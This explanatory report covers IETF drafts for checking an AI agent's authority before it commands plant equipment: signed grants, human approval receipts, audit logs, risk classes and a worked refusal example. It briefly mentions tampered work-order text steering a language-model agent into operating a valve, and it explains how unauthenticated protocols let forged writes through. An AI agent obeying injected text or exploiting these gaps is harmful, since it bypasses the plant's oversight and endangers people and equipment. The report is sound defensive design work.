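# Checking an AI agent's authority to command industrial equipment: how an evaluation point can be designed

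## What is a command-authority check, and why do control systems lack one?

A command-authority check tests whether the sender of a command is authorized to perform that operation on that device at that moment. The command must pass this check before it can move industrial equipment. Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that monitors and controls physical equipment such as pumps, breakers and production lines. Most OT has no command-authority check, so a controller usually carries out any well-formed command it receives over its network, whoever sent it.

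Engineers accepted this for a long time because they kept control networks separate from other networks, often with no outside connection. Clark and Chothia, in *A Comparison of Security ICS Communication Protocols*, give two reasons why this separation no longer holds. Attackers have built malware that can reach isolated networks, and owners have connected plants to wider networks to monitor and run several sites together. Software agents are now a new kind of sender on those networks. An agent is a software actor, usually built on an AI model, that issues control actions, which are requests that change a physical process or a device governing it. Several proposals from 2026 would add an evaluation point to the communication path. This function would check an agent's authority for each control action and accept or refuse the action.

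### The path from a screen to a valve

Suppose an operator wants the pressure in a vessel to settle at 8 bar. The operator does not move the valve directly. The operator changes a setpoint, the target value that an automatic controller works to hold, and the change passes through several machines:

1. The operator enters the new value at a human-machine interface (HMI), the screen from which staff watch and run the process.
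2. A supervisory system, often called SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), turns the entry into a write. This is a message that names a device, a tag (the label of one data point on that device) and a value.
3. An industrial protocol such as Modbus, DNP3 or OPC UA carries the write across the plant network.
4. A programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that reads sensors and runs a control program, stores the new value.
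5. On each pass through its program, the PLC compares the measured pressure with the setpoint and adjusts the valve to close the difference.

A command to a breaker tells it to open or close, with no target value to track. In a substation, a remote terminal unit (RTU) typically performs the PLC's function.

Das (2026), in *A Setpoint Write Is Not Actuation*, shows the same path with other senders besides the HMI: a manufacturing execution system (which manages production jobs), a bot that processes work orders, and an AI agent. The agent's model produces a request in JSON, a structured-text format, and a gateway translates it into DNP3 or Modbus, so the agent does not need to handle the industrial protocol itself. The PLC may then receive exactly what it would have received from an operator's screen.

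Das separates these occasional supervisory writes from the PLC's inner control loop, which repeats every few to tens of milliseconds and should never wait for an outside check. The writes are hard to undo because reversing a changed output takes another physical operation, starting from whatever pressure, flow or voltage the write produced.

### Zones, conduits and trust by location

Engineers commonly describe a plant network with the Purdue model, a stack of levels. *ATTP for Industrial Control Systems* (Sharif, 2026) uses a version with sensors and actuators at level 0, PLCs and RTUs at level 1, supervisory control at level 2, plant operations at level 3 and the enterprise network at level 4, with a buffer network between levels 3 and 4. Real installations are messier, with strict separation in some parts and open connectivity in others.

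Security engineers also divide a plant into zones and conduits, following IEC 62443, the international standard series for securing industrial control systems. A zone groups equipment with common security requirements and a common level of trust. A conduit groups the communication channels that link zones, and security controls belong there because traffic between zones crosses a trust boundary. According to *Secure Deployment of Industrial Communication Protocols*, by FieldComm Group, ODVA, OPC Foundation and PI, the model assumes that assets within a zone trust each other to the degree that the zone's security level requires.

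Control systems therefore tend to grant permission based on network location. Morrison and Whiteside (2026) observe in *Consented and Attributable Agent Authority for Operational-Technology Control Actions* that Modbus, DNP3 and similar protocols authenticate a command largely by its position on the network. This works when guards and locked doors control who can reach the network, and the four protocol bodies assume that only authenticated and authorised staff can enter the operating environment. It works less well for a program that arrives through a gateway. If a firewall rule lets an agent's traffic through a conduit, the agent can write to whatever that rule exposes, including devices that nobody meant it to access.

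### Four separate questions about one command

Four questions about a command are easy to confuse, and a plant can have a good answer to one but no answer to the others.

Authentication establishes who sent the command. For the pressure setpoint, it would show that the message came from a particular HMI or agent and was not forged. Whether that sender may perform the operation is a matter of authorisation. A maintenance agent, for example, might be allowed to read every pressure in the plant but not to change any.

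Under delegation, an agent issues a command on the authority of a principal, which is a person or an organisation acting through a person. The agent's signature identifies the agent, but it does not show whether the shift supervisor asked for 8 bar or the agent took the figure from an old work order. The problem also occurs outside industry. In *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity*, Reece (2026) argues that existing authorisation mechanisms, built for a single trust domain and a few steps of delegation, do not adequately express authority that agents pass on to other agents.

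The last question is whether the action is safe now, given the state of the process. A properly authorised person can still ask for a dangerous pressure. Elektroniktidningen's *Ingen AI-agent upptäckte den felaktiga sensorn* describes a test at the Swedish research institute RISE in which AI agents monitored a simulated timber kiln, diagnosed faults and requested measures within preset limits. A moisture sensor then drifted slowly away from the true value. None of the models identified the fault, no alarm went off, and the simulated timber was damaged. The test covered one simulated kiln and one kind of fault, so it gives little idea of how often agents would fail in service, but it shows that limits on what an agent may do do not protect against an agent that misreads the process.

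Plants have dedicated equipment for the worst cases, such as an emergency shutdown that acts when pressure passes a fixed limit. Das points out that most harmful writes never reach such a limit. For example, a setpoint well within the limit can still ruin a batch or wear out a pump.

### What one Modbus write contains

Modbus dates from 1979 and is still one of the most common industrial protocols. Sharif gives an example of a request to write to a single register, a numbered storage cell in the PLC. The request contains a transaction number (1), a unit number (1), a function code (6, "write single register"), a register address (100) and a value (500). The complete message is twelve bytes long in native Modbus/TCP, the version for ordinary networks.

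Those twelve bytes hold no signature, user name or key. The transaction number only pairs a reply with its request. The PLC accepts the write from any client that can open a connection to it, so the nearest thing to a sender's identity is a network address. The message has no field for a permission or a principal. It also has no timestamp, so a recorded copy would still work a week later. It gives no unit of measurement, so whether 500 means 50.0 bar or 500 revolutions per minute depends on how somebody programmed the PLC.

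Clark and Chothia cite Industroyer, Triton and FrostyGoop as attacks showing that someone who penetrates the network can send commands to controllers. Sharif goes further, claiming that every major attack on industrial control exploited the absence of message-level authentication, and proposes signed messages as the remedy. One of Sharif's examples is the 2021 incident at the Oldsmar water works, where, by Sharif's account, the attacker reached the HMI remotely and used it to raise the dose of sodium hydroxide. If that HMI had signed its commands, it would have signed the attacker's too, because a signature ties a command to a machine or a key but doesn't establish who is directing the machine.

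### What the secured protocols add

Better versions exist. They improve authentication a good deal and authorisation somewhat.

DNP3 is used mainly to control power grids. Since 2012 its standard has included Secure Authentication version 5 (SAv5), which lets a device in a substation verify cryptographically which control station sent a message. Clark and Chothia draw on an analysis by Cremers, Dehnel-Wild and Milner, who modelled the design in Tamarin, a program that looks for attacks on a protocol and can prove that none exist within the model. The proven properties that matter most for commands are that the device accepts a command as coming from a given station only if that station sent it, and that an attacker cannot replay it. DNP3-SAv5 was the only purpose-built protocol in Clark and Chothia's comparison that failed no test, although the existing model left some properties unchecked.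 Such proofs assume perfect cryptography and cover only the design, so a vendor's faulty code can still break the proven properties.

OPC UA, a newer standard for connecting equipment from different makers, authenticates the machine and the user separately. Client and server present certificates, and the user then logs in with a password, a certificate or a token from an authorisation service, or stays anonymous. A server can assign users roles with specific permissions. A plant can also switch much of this off, since OPC UA runs in one of three modes: None, Sign (which protects messages against alteration) and SignEncrypt (which also hides their contents).

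Sign mode has a weakness that is relevant to agents. The token that identifies a session travels in clear text, and an attacker who also obtains the client's secret key can take over the open session and impersonate its user. A person's session at an HMI is usually short, but Clark and Chothia note that automated clients with fixed credentials may keep a session open for weeks or indefinitely.

Modbus/TCP Security wraps the original Modbus message in TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic. Both sides must present certificates, and a certificate can carry a role field, which a PLC could use to let a role read registers but not write to them. The standard IEC 62351-8 likewise adds roles to certificates for power-system protocols over TLS. The register write inside the TLS connection is unchanged. A role can establish that this kind of client may write, but not that anyone wanted register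 100 set to 500 today.

An authenticated protocol can also be less secure than it sounds. Siemens's S7Comm-Plus authenticates its messages, but the engineering software that commands the PLCs has no long-term key of its own. According to Clark and Chothia, an attacker who extracts the PLC's public key from one copy of that software can forge a session with any PLC of the matching model and firmware.

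None of these protocols requires a write to identify the person whose order an agent is carrying out. OPC UA comes closest, because it can identify a user separately from the client machine. But the login covers a whole session, which may contain thousands of writes. Das raises this objection to operator logins generally, since whoever holds the session can write to every tag within its reach.

It is harder to establish how many plants use the secured versions than what those versions do. In a February 2026 guide quoted by MeriTalk, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) writes that secure versions have existed for over two decades but that a variety of barriers have prevented their wide adoption. WaterISAC's *CISA Releases “Barriers to Secure OT Communication” Guidance for Owners and Operators* (2026) explains that CISA worked with equipment manufacturers and standards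 bodies on the guide and based it on interviews with plant owners and operators. Such interviews can help explain why plants don't use the secure versions, but they don't measure how many do.

Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on* lists several practical reasons. Upgrading a component for secure communication can cost as much as the component did, sometimes with licence fees on top. Most of the operators found certificates difficult to deploy and maintain, and some feared that an expired certificate would cause a critical safety message to be lost. Others assumed that security means encrypting everything, which would prevent their monitoring tools from reading the traffic. Signing messages without encrypting them would be enough to stop forged commands.

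Sharif states that plants rarely deploy DNP3 Secure Authentication and that OPC UA implementations frequently disable signing for speed, but gives no figures for either claim. Clark and Chothia counted products that support a newer option. Of 565 products in the OPC Foundation's marketplace, 43 claimed support for version 1.05 of OPC UA, and three of those listed its elliptic-curve security. FieldComm Group, ODVA, OPC Foundation and PI acknowledge that many deployments still lack built-in authentication and authorisation, and that security then relies heavily on the surrounding environment. Their admission is more telling because they maintain many of these protocols and have little reason to criticise them.

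### What agents do in plants today

How urgent this is depends on how many agents already send commands to equipment. The public record of 2025 and 2026 suggests that few do, and most of the products it names only give advice.

In 2026, Emerson announced five agents for power and water plants. They rank alarms, trace causes, watch for failing equipment and recommend changes for engineers to review, according to Automation World's *Emerson Expands Ovation AI Portfolio with New Intelligent Agents*. Canadian Mining Journal's *Emerson adds AI agents to engineering, production software* describes another set of Emerson agents that work further from the machinery, in process simulation and production planning. Chevron and TotalEnergies tried Honeywell's control-room assistant in live operations. It predicted alarms five to ten minutes ahead, and the operator took the corrective action, according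 to Express Computer's *Honeywell launches AI-powered Experion Operations Assistant to enhance industrial control room decision-making*.

Some companies are working to remove the manual step. The chemical producer Evonik Oxeno runs AI process models in live operation at Marl and Antwerp. In its published method, operators review each recommendation before adjusting the plant, and average daily steam use in one distillation process fell by 6% after a dashboard based on the models was introduced. The company is now developing automated transfer of the results to the control system, according to Chemical Processing's *Evonik Applies AI Models to Live C4 Plant Operations*. In October 2026, Schneider Electric, NVIDIA and Hewlett Packard Enterprise announced agents that would "recommend or initiate corrective actions" while personnel keep control of critical decisions, according to Chemical Processing's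 *Schneider Electric, NVIDIA and HPE Develop Industrial AI Agents*. Those agents are still in development, and "initiate" could mean anything from opening a maintenance ticket to stopping a pump.

The clearest case of agents that do command equipment is at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Yokogawa (2025) describes several coordinated agents that directly control the removal of acid gas. They use reinforcement learning, in which software learns a control policy by trial and reward. Yokogawa trained them on a simulator of the plant, evaluated their reliability, and then connected them through the plant's existing control system so that its safety functions would still apply. The company reports that the plant used 10% to 15% less amine and steam and about 5% less power, and needed far fewer manual interventions. These are the vendor's initial results, published while a detailed evaluation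 was still under way.

The Fadhili agents, which Yokogawa built for one process, are not language models. An agent built on a language model carries a different risk because it may read alarm histories and work orders. Das lists tampered work-order text among the threats, and a sentence in a maintenance note could lead such an agent to operate a valve. None of the named products has a documented example of a language-model agent writing directly to plant equipment.

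People who work in the field see much the same. TechTarget's *Industrial AI agents are not autonomous equipment* describes present use as more coordination than control. In *Agentic AI in OT*, Krans and Idzikowski (2026), who work for a firm that builds control systems, place most deployments in the earliest phase, monitoring and notification. They also report that engineers and operators are trying out AI tools on their own, often without clear rules for how the tools may interact with critical systems. Vendors' announcements would not capture this use. Sharif's opening claim that control systems "increasingly incorporate autonomous AI agents" therefore goes beyond the documented cases. But plants replace equipment slowly, so a check designed only after agents arrive would come late.

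### The gap and the three drafts

Morrison and Whiteside describe two separate bodies of standards work, one on agent identity on the web and in company clouds, and the other on industrial security. In the first, for example, Web Bot Auth specifies how an automated agent signs its web requests, but deliberately leaves out any link between the signing key and a human principal. The framework in *Agent-to-Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and Rosomakho, 2026) applies existing identity and login standards to agents that call one another. In industrial security, IEC 62443, the US guide NIST SP 800-82, and the NERC CIP rules for the North American power grid require plants to identify actors, control use and keep records of consequential actions, but do not specify how a command from an agent should carry proof of authority.

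Morrison and Whiteside argue that between the two there is no interoperable way for such a command to carry a revocable, auditable statement of the authority behind it. They propose a Command Authority Envelope, a signed structure that accompanies each control action for the evaluation point to examine.

The protocols described above support the claim, but a plant can already put its own gateway in front of a PLC, write its own rules for an agent and keep its own log. Morrison and Whiteside acknowledge that operators meet the existing requirements with custom and often manual evidence. Plants still lack a common form of proof that equipment from different vendors could verify.

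Two other proposals address neighbouring parts of the problem. Sharif would sign every message and grade agents by trust level. Das would tie permission to the exact device, tag and value, and verify it in the last software component that can still refuse the write. All three are Internet-Drafts, working documents that anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body behind most internet standards. A draft lapses after six months unless a new version replaces it. The latest versions known in early December 2026 are these:

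| Draft | First version | Latest version | Lapses | Intended status | Authors' affiliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morrison and Whiteside | 3 July 2026 | 31 August 2026 (third) | 4 March 2027 | Informational | Alter Meridian Pty Ltd; independent |
| Sharif | 31 March 2026 | 26 August 2026 (second) | 27 February 2027 | Standards Track | CyberSecAI Ltd |
| Das | 27 August 2026 | 27 August 2026 (first) | 28 February 2027 | Informational | "Independent Inventor" |

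All three drafts are individual submissions without IETF endorsement. "Standards Track" on Sharif's draft is the status Sharif hopes for, and it was already on the first version in March. Morrison (2026) began the envelope draft alone. In the second version, dated 22 July, Morrison deliberately left the encoding section thin and invited a co-author with deep knowledge of OT protocols. Whiteside's name appears on the third version, which describes Sharif's draft as the only other proposal that directly addresses agent authority for industrial control. Das's draft had come out four days before that version.

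In the third version, Morrison and Whiteside also give the function that evaluates commands its own name. Earlier versions assigned that function to the conduit, but in IEC 62443 a conduit is a grouping of channels and doesn't evaluate anything. They report that no interoperable implementation of the envelope existed at the end of August 2026, and they ask for an independent one, tested against a single real control protocol.

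## What must a command carry to show that an agent has authority?

Morrison and Whiteside propose a Command Authority Envelope (CAE) with five parts, which they call bindings: the agent's identity, a reference to the principal, an authorisation grant, human approval for the more serious actions, and an audit record.

Morrison and Whiteside introduce no new cryptography and take most of the formats from other documents. Their contribution is to require all the parts together and to have the evaluation point refuse a command when a required part is missing. This matters because an identity proof, a delegation and an approval can each pass their own checks while referring to different actions, as Iman Schrock, whose company EMILIA Protocol develops formats for human approval, points out in *Authorization Evidence Chains* (2026). Bu (2026), in *Agent Principal Binding*, likewise treats who authorised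 a task, which running agent is acting and what authority it received as separate claims.

Suppose a maintenance agent whose principal is the shift supervisor asks to raise the setpoint of pressure controller PC-12 to 8 bar.

### The agent and its principal

The envelope must identify the agent by a discoverable identifier, which lets a verifier find the agent's public key without depending on the evaluation point. The agent signs its request with the matching private key, using HTTP Message Signatures, an IETF standard for signing web requests. A valid signature shows only that someone with the private key sent the request, and that could be a thief who copied the key.

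The standard suits web traffic better than plant traffic because it signs HTTP messages, and a Modbus write is not one. If a gateway translates the agent's request into Modbus, the signature covers only the request to the gateway, and the PLC still receives an unsigned write.

For plants that can reach the public DNS, the internet's directory of names, Morrison and Whiteside recommend a format that Morrison designed. *Discovery of Model Context Protocol Servers via DNS TXT Records* (Morrison, 2026) defines three text records that a domain's owner can publish. One gives the address, and optionally the key, of a server that offers tools to AI agents. Another describes the organisation that runs the server. The third ties a public key to a handle, such as ~alice for a person or a name ending in .bot for a software agent. Anyone who relies on this handle record must validate it with DNSSEC, which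 adds signatures to DNS answers so that an attacker cannot substitute a false key in transit.

This format is still unsettled. The handle record points to a log of the identity's history, including key changes and revocation, but Morrison acknowledges that no published specification yet explains how to check that log. The October revision also labels its examples of publishing a handle record "NOT RECOMMENDED".

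The envelope must also name the principal. Morrison and Whiteside require a resolvable identity handle, meaning a name that a verifier can look up, so the plain text "shift supervisor" is not enough. If the principal is an organisation, the handle should lead to the person who acts for it. The evaluation point refuses any command without a principal, except in the lowest risk class.

The reference proves little by itself, since an agent could put anybody's handle in its request. The supervisor's signature on the grant is the evidence that the supervisor agreed. Morrison and Whiteside don't specify a format for the principal's handle. They list at least one existing document for each of the other four bindings, but here they only restate the requirement. Morrison's handle record is an obvious candidate because it covers people, though Morrison and Whiteside don't specify it for this use. Two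 plants could therefore name their principals in incompatible ways and both meet the requirement.

### The authorisation grant

An authorisation grant is the principal's standing permission for an agent to perform a certain operation. The envelope carries a reference to it. Morrison and Whiteside accept any format that meets six requirements:

- **G1.** The principal whose authority the action invokes has signed the grant.
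- **G2.** The grant names the asset, the control verb (the operation, such as "write setpoint" or "open") and the authorised agent.
- **G3.** It carries an expiry.
- **G4.** It is content-addressed, meaning that its identifier is a hash computed from its contents. A record can then point to exactly the grant that was in force.
- **G5.** The principal can revoke it, and the evaluation point can either establish whether that has happened or refuse the command because it cannot.
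- **G6.** The evaluation point can test whether the grant covers the specific action, and can refuse with a distinguishable reason if any requirement fails.

Suppose the supervisor signs a grant that lets the maintenance agent write the setpoint of PC-12 until Friday at 18:00. The grant covers the agent's request for 8 bar, but not opening a vent valve, a setpoint write by another agent, or the same write on Saturday. If the supervisor later signs a wider grant, it has a different hash, so nobody can present it as the grant that applied on Thursday.

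The asset in a grant can be a single data point, a device, a conduit or a whole zone, so the supervisor could let the agent write every setpoint in the zone. Morrison and Whiteside write that a broad grant satisfies the requirement "exactly to the overlap". For this request, the zone-wide grant therefore counts only as permission to write the setpoint of PC-12. The evaluation point may not infer permission to command a valve just outside the zone from that grant, or infer any permission from an operator having once enrolled the agent.

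The overlap rule governs how the evaluation point interprets a grant, but it does not limit how broad the grant can be. A zone-wide grant overlaps with every setpoint in the zone, so the evaluation point can accept the holder's writes to each setpoint in turn. Morrison and Whiteside recommend naming the exact asset, verb and agent to protect against compromised agents, but a zone-wide grant would still meet all six requirements.

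None of the six mentions the value of the command either, so permission to write the setpoint covers both 8 bar and 80 bar unless the grant format adds a limit. The draft relies on its risk classes to treat the two differently.

Morrison and Whiteside know of one format that they say meets all six requirements, EP-CONSENT-GRANT-v1. Schrock specified and implemented it after reviewing the first version of the draft and finding that no existing format filled this role. Morrison and Whiteside cite the specification from a GitHub repository, so it has less standing than even an Internet-Draft.

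There are two reasons for caution about the match. First, Schrock also contributed the substance of the grant section, so the same person helped write the test and built the only format said to pass it. Second, Morrison and Whiteside's summary of the format lists an asset, a verb and an expiry, but not the agent, which G2 requires. Their list of reasons for refusal doesn't include a wrong agent either. The full specification may settle whether the format names the agent.

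The consent grant in *Consent Settlement* (Morrison, 2026) lacks information needed to show that an agent may command industrial equipment. Morrison designed it for agents that pay to read an attribute about a person, such as an identity detail. That person signs the grant, which permits a read. An industrial grant permits an action on equipment, and the person whose authority the agent uses signs it. Before using Morrison's grant, a plant would have to add fields for the asset, the verb and the agent.

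### Approval of one exact action

A grant can cover many commands over a long period. For the most serious actions, Morrison and Whiteside also require an approval receipt, in which a named person approves one exact action before it runs. The approver signs a digest, a short fingerprint computed from the action's details. The receipt has its own expiry and can be used only once.

Keeping the grant and the approval separate prevents either from being used as the other. If a grant could replace an approval, the agent could open a breaker using a signature the supervisor gave weeks earlier, when nobody knew what state the plant would be in. If an approval could serve as a grant, consent to one breaker operation would become permission to repeat it. The two signatures may also come from different people, since the approver need not be the principal.

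The format for attaching the approval comes from Schrock (2026), in *Binding Named-Human Authorization Evidence into Agent-Action Records*. Schrock counted eleven documents on agents that reserve a place for human authorisation without defining what may fill it. In Schrock's format, a record either contains the approval, including the approver's signature, or refers to it by digest. Morrison and Whiteside adopt Schrock's five rules for both forms:

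- **B1.** The evaluation point must verify a signature or match a digest. A field that merely states that a human approved counts for nothing.
- **B2.** The approved action must agree with the requested one. A mismatch makes the approval invalid.
- **B3.** A sound signature is not enough. The evaluation point must also have stored the issuer's key as trusted beforehand, through a separate channel.
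- **B4.** A missing approval is missing evidence and never implies consent.
- **B5.** If both forms are available, they must match.

For B2, Morrison and Whiteside require the asset and verb to match, which again leaves out the value. The receipt format they recommend, from Schrock's *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (2026), is stricter. Its digest also covers the action's parameters, so an approval for 8 bar has a different digest from a request for 80 bar.

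A valid receipt proves that a particular key signed a particular action. According to Schrock (2026), in *The EMILIA Protocol Architecture*, it doesn't establish that the approver understood the action, that the action was lawful or safe, or that it took place. A separate directory ties the key to a person, so the receipt identifies that person only as reliably as the directory does. Schrock describes the method for tying keys to named people as still in progress.

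### The audit record

The last part of the envelope is a record that lets an investigator attribute the action later. Morrison and Whiteside say it must show the agent, the principal, the grant, the approval if the action needed one, the asset and the time. The value is missing here as well. If the action was approved, the record includes the approval's digest, which can be traced to the exact action. Without an approval, a record could contain everything on the list and still not show whether the agent asked for 8 bar or 9.

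For the format, they use two IETF standards from June 2026. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (RFC 9943), by Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, describes how an issuer signs a statement and submits it to a transparency service. The service verifies the signature, applies its registration policy, adds the statement to an append-only log and issues a log receipt. The standard focuses on software supply chains but allows other uses. *CBOR Object Signing and Encryption (COSE) Receipts* (RFC 9942), by Steele, Birkholz and colleagues, defines the format of the log receipt, which is different from an approval receipt.

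The log receipt contains an inclusion proof, which shows that the log holds the statement. Steele and colleagues specify a variant in which the log is a Merkle tree. The service hashes every entry, hashes the results together in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single value, the root, remains. The service then signs the root.

Birkholz and colleagues give an example with eight entries, numbered from 0 to 7, and a receipt for entry 7. The receipt holds the size of the tree, the number of the entry and three hashes. A verifier who has the statement proceeds as follows:

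1. Hash the statement, which gives the hash of entry 7.
2. Combine it with the first hash in the receipt, for entry 6. The result covers entries 6 and 7.
3. Combine this with the second hash, which covers entries 4 and 5. The result covers entries 4 to 7.
4. Combine this with the third hash, which covers entries 0 to 3. The result is the root.
5. Check the service's signature on that root.

Changing even one character of the statement produces a different root, so the signature check fails. The proof stays small as the log grows, because a proof for a log of *n* entries contains at most log₂ *n* hashes, rounded up. For a million entries that is 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with the 32-byte hashes used here. The verifier needs the service's public key but no connection to the service.

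An inclusion proof does not show whether the service has since rewritten other parts of its log. Steele and colleagues define a consistency proof for this purpose, which shows that a newer version of the log still contains the older version unchanged. Birkholz and colleagues require services to support inclusion proofs but leave consistency proofs optional, so plant staff who distrust the log's operator should ask for both.

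If a plant is worried about confidentiality, the issuer can log a hash of a statement and keep the full text on site. But Steele and colleagues warn that a receipt reveals the log's size, so receipts from a log used only for breaker operations would show how many operations the plant had recorded.

A logged statement can still be false, because the service may log it without interpreting its contents. Birkholz and colleagues note that transparency holds a dishonest issuer accountable but does not prevent the dishonesty. Morrison and Whiteside add a label that states how someone corroborated the record, using a fixed vocabulary that Morrison is drafting. The evaluation point must refuse a command if its record has no label or if the label has lapsed to uncertain. Morrison and Whiteside concede that the label can describe how a claim came to be believed but cannot show that a valve moved.

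In the August version, the envelope must carry the record when the command arrives, together with proof that the log already holds it. But Morrison and Whiteside also want the record to state what the evaluation point observed, including cases where it cannot determine whether the action took effect. Nobody can know that before the action. A plant would probably need one statement before the command and another afterwards, but the draft describes only one and doesn't specify who signs it. The agent has to present the record, but the evaluation point makes the observations in it.

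Logging before the command also adds a delay, because the standard requires the service to register a statement before it releases the log receipt, and the service may deliver the receipt some time later.

### Which actions need which evidence

The evidence required depends on what the action could do physically. Morrison and Whiteside define three risk classes:

- **Observe** covers reading the state of the process, such as the pressure in the vessel. A read is not a control action, so this class applies only where a plant chooses to put reads through the check.
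- **Adjust** covers a change within limits that the plant has approved in advance. An example is moving a setpoint inside a range that an interlock enforces (an interlock is a mechanism that blocks unsafe states).
- **State-change** covers a change with consequences for safety or reliability. Examples are operating a breaker, changing a controller's mode, or moving a setpoint outside its interlocked range.

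| Binding | Observe | Adjust | State-change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent identity | Required | Required | Required |
| Principal reference | Optional | Required | Required |
| Authorisation grant | Optional | Required | Required |
| Human approval | Optional | Recommended; the plant may require it | Required |
| Audit record | Required | Required | Required |

The draft gives examples but no general list that assigns commands to classes. Each plant assigns them based on its process hazard analysis, in which engineers work out what could go wrong and how serious it would be. If the interlocked range for PC-12 ends at 9 bar, a request for 8 bar is an Adjust action and a request for 10 bar is a State-change action that needs an approver, even though both are the same kind of write to the same register. The evaluation point therefore needs the requested value and the plant's limits, neither of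 which is in the grant. A plant with a more dangerous substance in the vessel might put every change to that setpoint in the highest class.

A plant may divide the classes further, but nobody may lower an action's class to avoid a requirement. The hazard analysis needs to be accurate, because an action wrongly classed as Adjust can run without anyone checking it first. Morrison and Whiteside also recommend aligning the classes with the Security Levels of IEC 62443. The fit is awkward, because the classes are based on physical consequences and the Security Levels on how capable an attacker the defences must withstand.

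### What changed in August and what remains open

The 31 August version is much more specific than the 22 July version. In the July version, Morrison required a "consent grant" to come from the principal, who could revoke it, and to name an asset, a verb and an expiry. The August version adds the principal's signature, the agent's name and the content address. For approvals, the July version accepted a lasting record that identified who had resolved the action, while the August version requires that person's own signature over the action. The July version let the envelope "carry, or commit to" the audit record, which eased the timing problem, and it did not prescribe the two log standards. It also required each plant to declare how long it keeps the record, a requirement the August version drops.

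Neither version defines an outer encoding, the rule for packing the five bindings into one message (the envelope). Morrison and Whiteside require only that the encoding work offline, not weaken the security of the underlying connection, and include a timestamp with a maximum age and a nonce (a number used only once) so that an attacker cannot replay an old envelope. They call the envelope a signed structure but don't specify whose key signs it. Two vendors could follow the draft and build equipment that cannot read each other's envelopes, although a common form of proof is the proposal's main advantage over a plant's own gateway.

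They don't bind the envelope to any control protocol either. The twelve-byte Modbus write has no room for it, so a plant must send the envelope separately and match it to the write. Sharif's draft defines signed messages for Modbus/TCP, OPC UA and two lightweight messaging protocols, MQTT and CoAP, and Morrison and Whiteside suggest that these messages could carry the envelope. The envelope also doesn't protect the value in transit. That protection depends on the connection, and plain Modbus provides none, so an attacker on the network could change 8 bar to 80 after the agent had proved its authority.

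Of the formats inside the envelope, HTTP Message Signatures and the two log standards are published, but those for finding the agent's key and recording human approval are individual drafts by Morrison or Schrock. Morrison and Whiteside expect their reliance on such drafts to delay publication of their own.

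## How does the evaluation point decide whether to accept a command?

The evaluation point checks each command separately, even if it has already accepted others from the same agent. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) argues for this approach wherever agents call software tools, because a broad credential issued at the start doesn't show whether a particular action falls within what the user delegated. The paper draws on complete mediation, the established security principle that a system checks every access at the point of use.

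Morrison and Whiteside require the check to happen before the command reaches the process. The evaluation point must refuse the command if any part of the envelope that the risk class requires is absent, malformed, expired, revoked or unverifiable. They do not prescribe an order for the checks or explain how to map a command's bytes to the asset and operation named in a grant. The other drafts give more detailed procedures. Schrock lists eleven ordered steps for verifying a human approval, Sharif lists twelve for a signed Modbus write, and Das provides pseudocode.

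### The decision in eleven steps

The steps below put Morrison and Whiteside's rules into a workable order and fill the gaps between them. "Stated" marks what their draft requires, and "reconstructed" marks what it omits but an implementation would need. If any of steps 1 to 8 fails, the evaluation point refuses the command.

1. Parse the command and its envelope. *Stated for the envelope, reconstructed for the command.*
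2. Map the command to an asset and an operation, using a table of the plant's equipment. *Reconstructed.*
3. Assign the risk class, which determines the evidence the envelope must contain. *Stated, but comparing the requested value with the plant's limits is reconstructed.*
4. Check that the envelope is fresh, with a timestamp within the maximum age and a nonce that has not appeared before. *The two fields are stated, and the memory of earlier nonces is reconstructed.*
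5. Verify the agent's signature and look up the principal. *Stated.*
6. Verify the grant: the principal's signature, the expiry, the revocation state, and whether it covers this asset, operation and agent. *Stated.*
7. Verify the audit record and the proof that the log holds it. *Stated.*
8. If the class requires approval, verify the approval receipt: the approver's signature, the stored key, the match with this action, the expiry, and that nobody has used the receipt before. *Stated.*
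9. Record the receipt as spent, on storage that survives a restart. *Stated, but doing so before dispatch is reconstructed.*
10. Dispatch the command. *Stated.*
11. Observe the process and record the outcome. *Stated, but without a method or a time limit.*

The evaluation point classifies the command early because it needs the class to tell which evidence is missing. It checks the approval last because an approval works only once. The draft requires the evaluation point to record each receipt it accepts as spent. If it accepted the receipt first and then found that the grant had expired, the approver would have to sign again even though the action never happened.

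A command may also wait in a queue after passing the checks. Das gives the example of a work permit that expires during the wait, so Das repeats the essential checks immediately before the write. The permission in that example lasts five seconds. An evaluation point that queues commands would need to repeat the time-dependent checks just before step 9.

### A boiler and a breaker

In this invented example, an agent manages energy use in a factory on behalf of the shift supervisor, who has signed two grants, both valid until 18:00. One lets the agent write the setpoint of the boiler controller TC-3, and the other lets it open breaker Q7, which feeds a standby pump. An interlock keeps the boiler setpoint between 160 °C and 185 °C. The plant classifies setpoint changes within that range as Adjust and all breaker operations as State-change.

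At 10:02 the agent asks to raise TC-3 from 170 °C to 178 °C. The command writes the value 1780 to Modbus register address 40, which the plant's table lists as the setpoint of TC-3 in tenths of a degree. The command's class is Adjust. The envelope is fresh, the agent's signature is valid, the grant covers the write, and the log holds the audit record. This plant does not require approval for Adjust actions, so the evaluation point skips steps 8 and 9 and sends the write. It then reads the register back and records that the controller holds the new setpoint.

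The agent next wants to isolate the standby pump. It asks three times to open Q7, and the evaluation point refuses each time:

| Time | Evidence with the request | Failed step | Reason for refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:05 | Valid grant, no approval receipt | 8 | Approval missing |
| 10:09 | Valid grant, and a receipt in which the duty engineer approved opening Q8 | 8 | Approval names another asset |
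| 10:14 | Receipt for Q7, but the stored revocation list is older than the plant allows | 6 | Revocation state unknown |

At 10:05 the agent has general permission to open breaker Q7, but no person has approved opening it now. At 10:09 the engineer's signature is genuine, but the agent had named the wrong breaker when it asked for approval. The mismatch makes the approval invalid, so the evaluation point can't count it even as partial evidence.

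At 10:14 the agent's evidence is in order, but the plant's revocation list is out of date. The evaluation point stops at step 6, before it reaches the approval, so the approval remains unused. Once the list is current, the agent can present the same receipt in a new envelope if the receipt has not expired. Giving separate reasons for refusal is useful because a technician can fix the revocation list, but only an approver can supply a missing approval.

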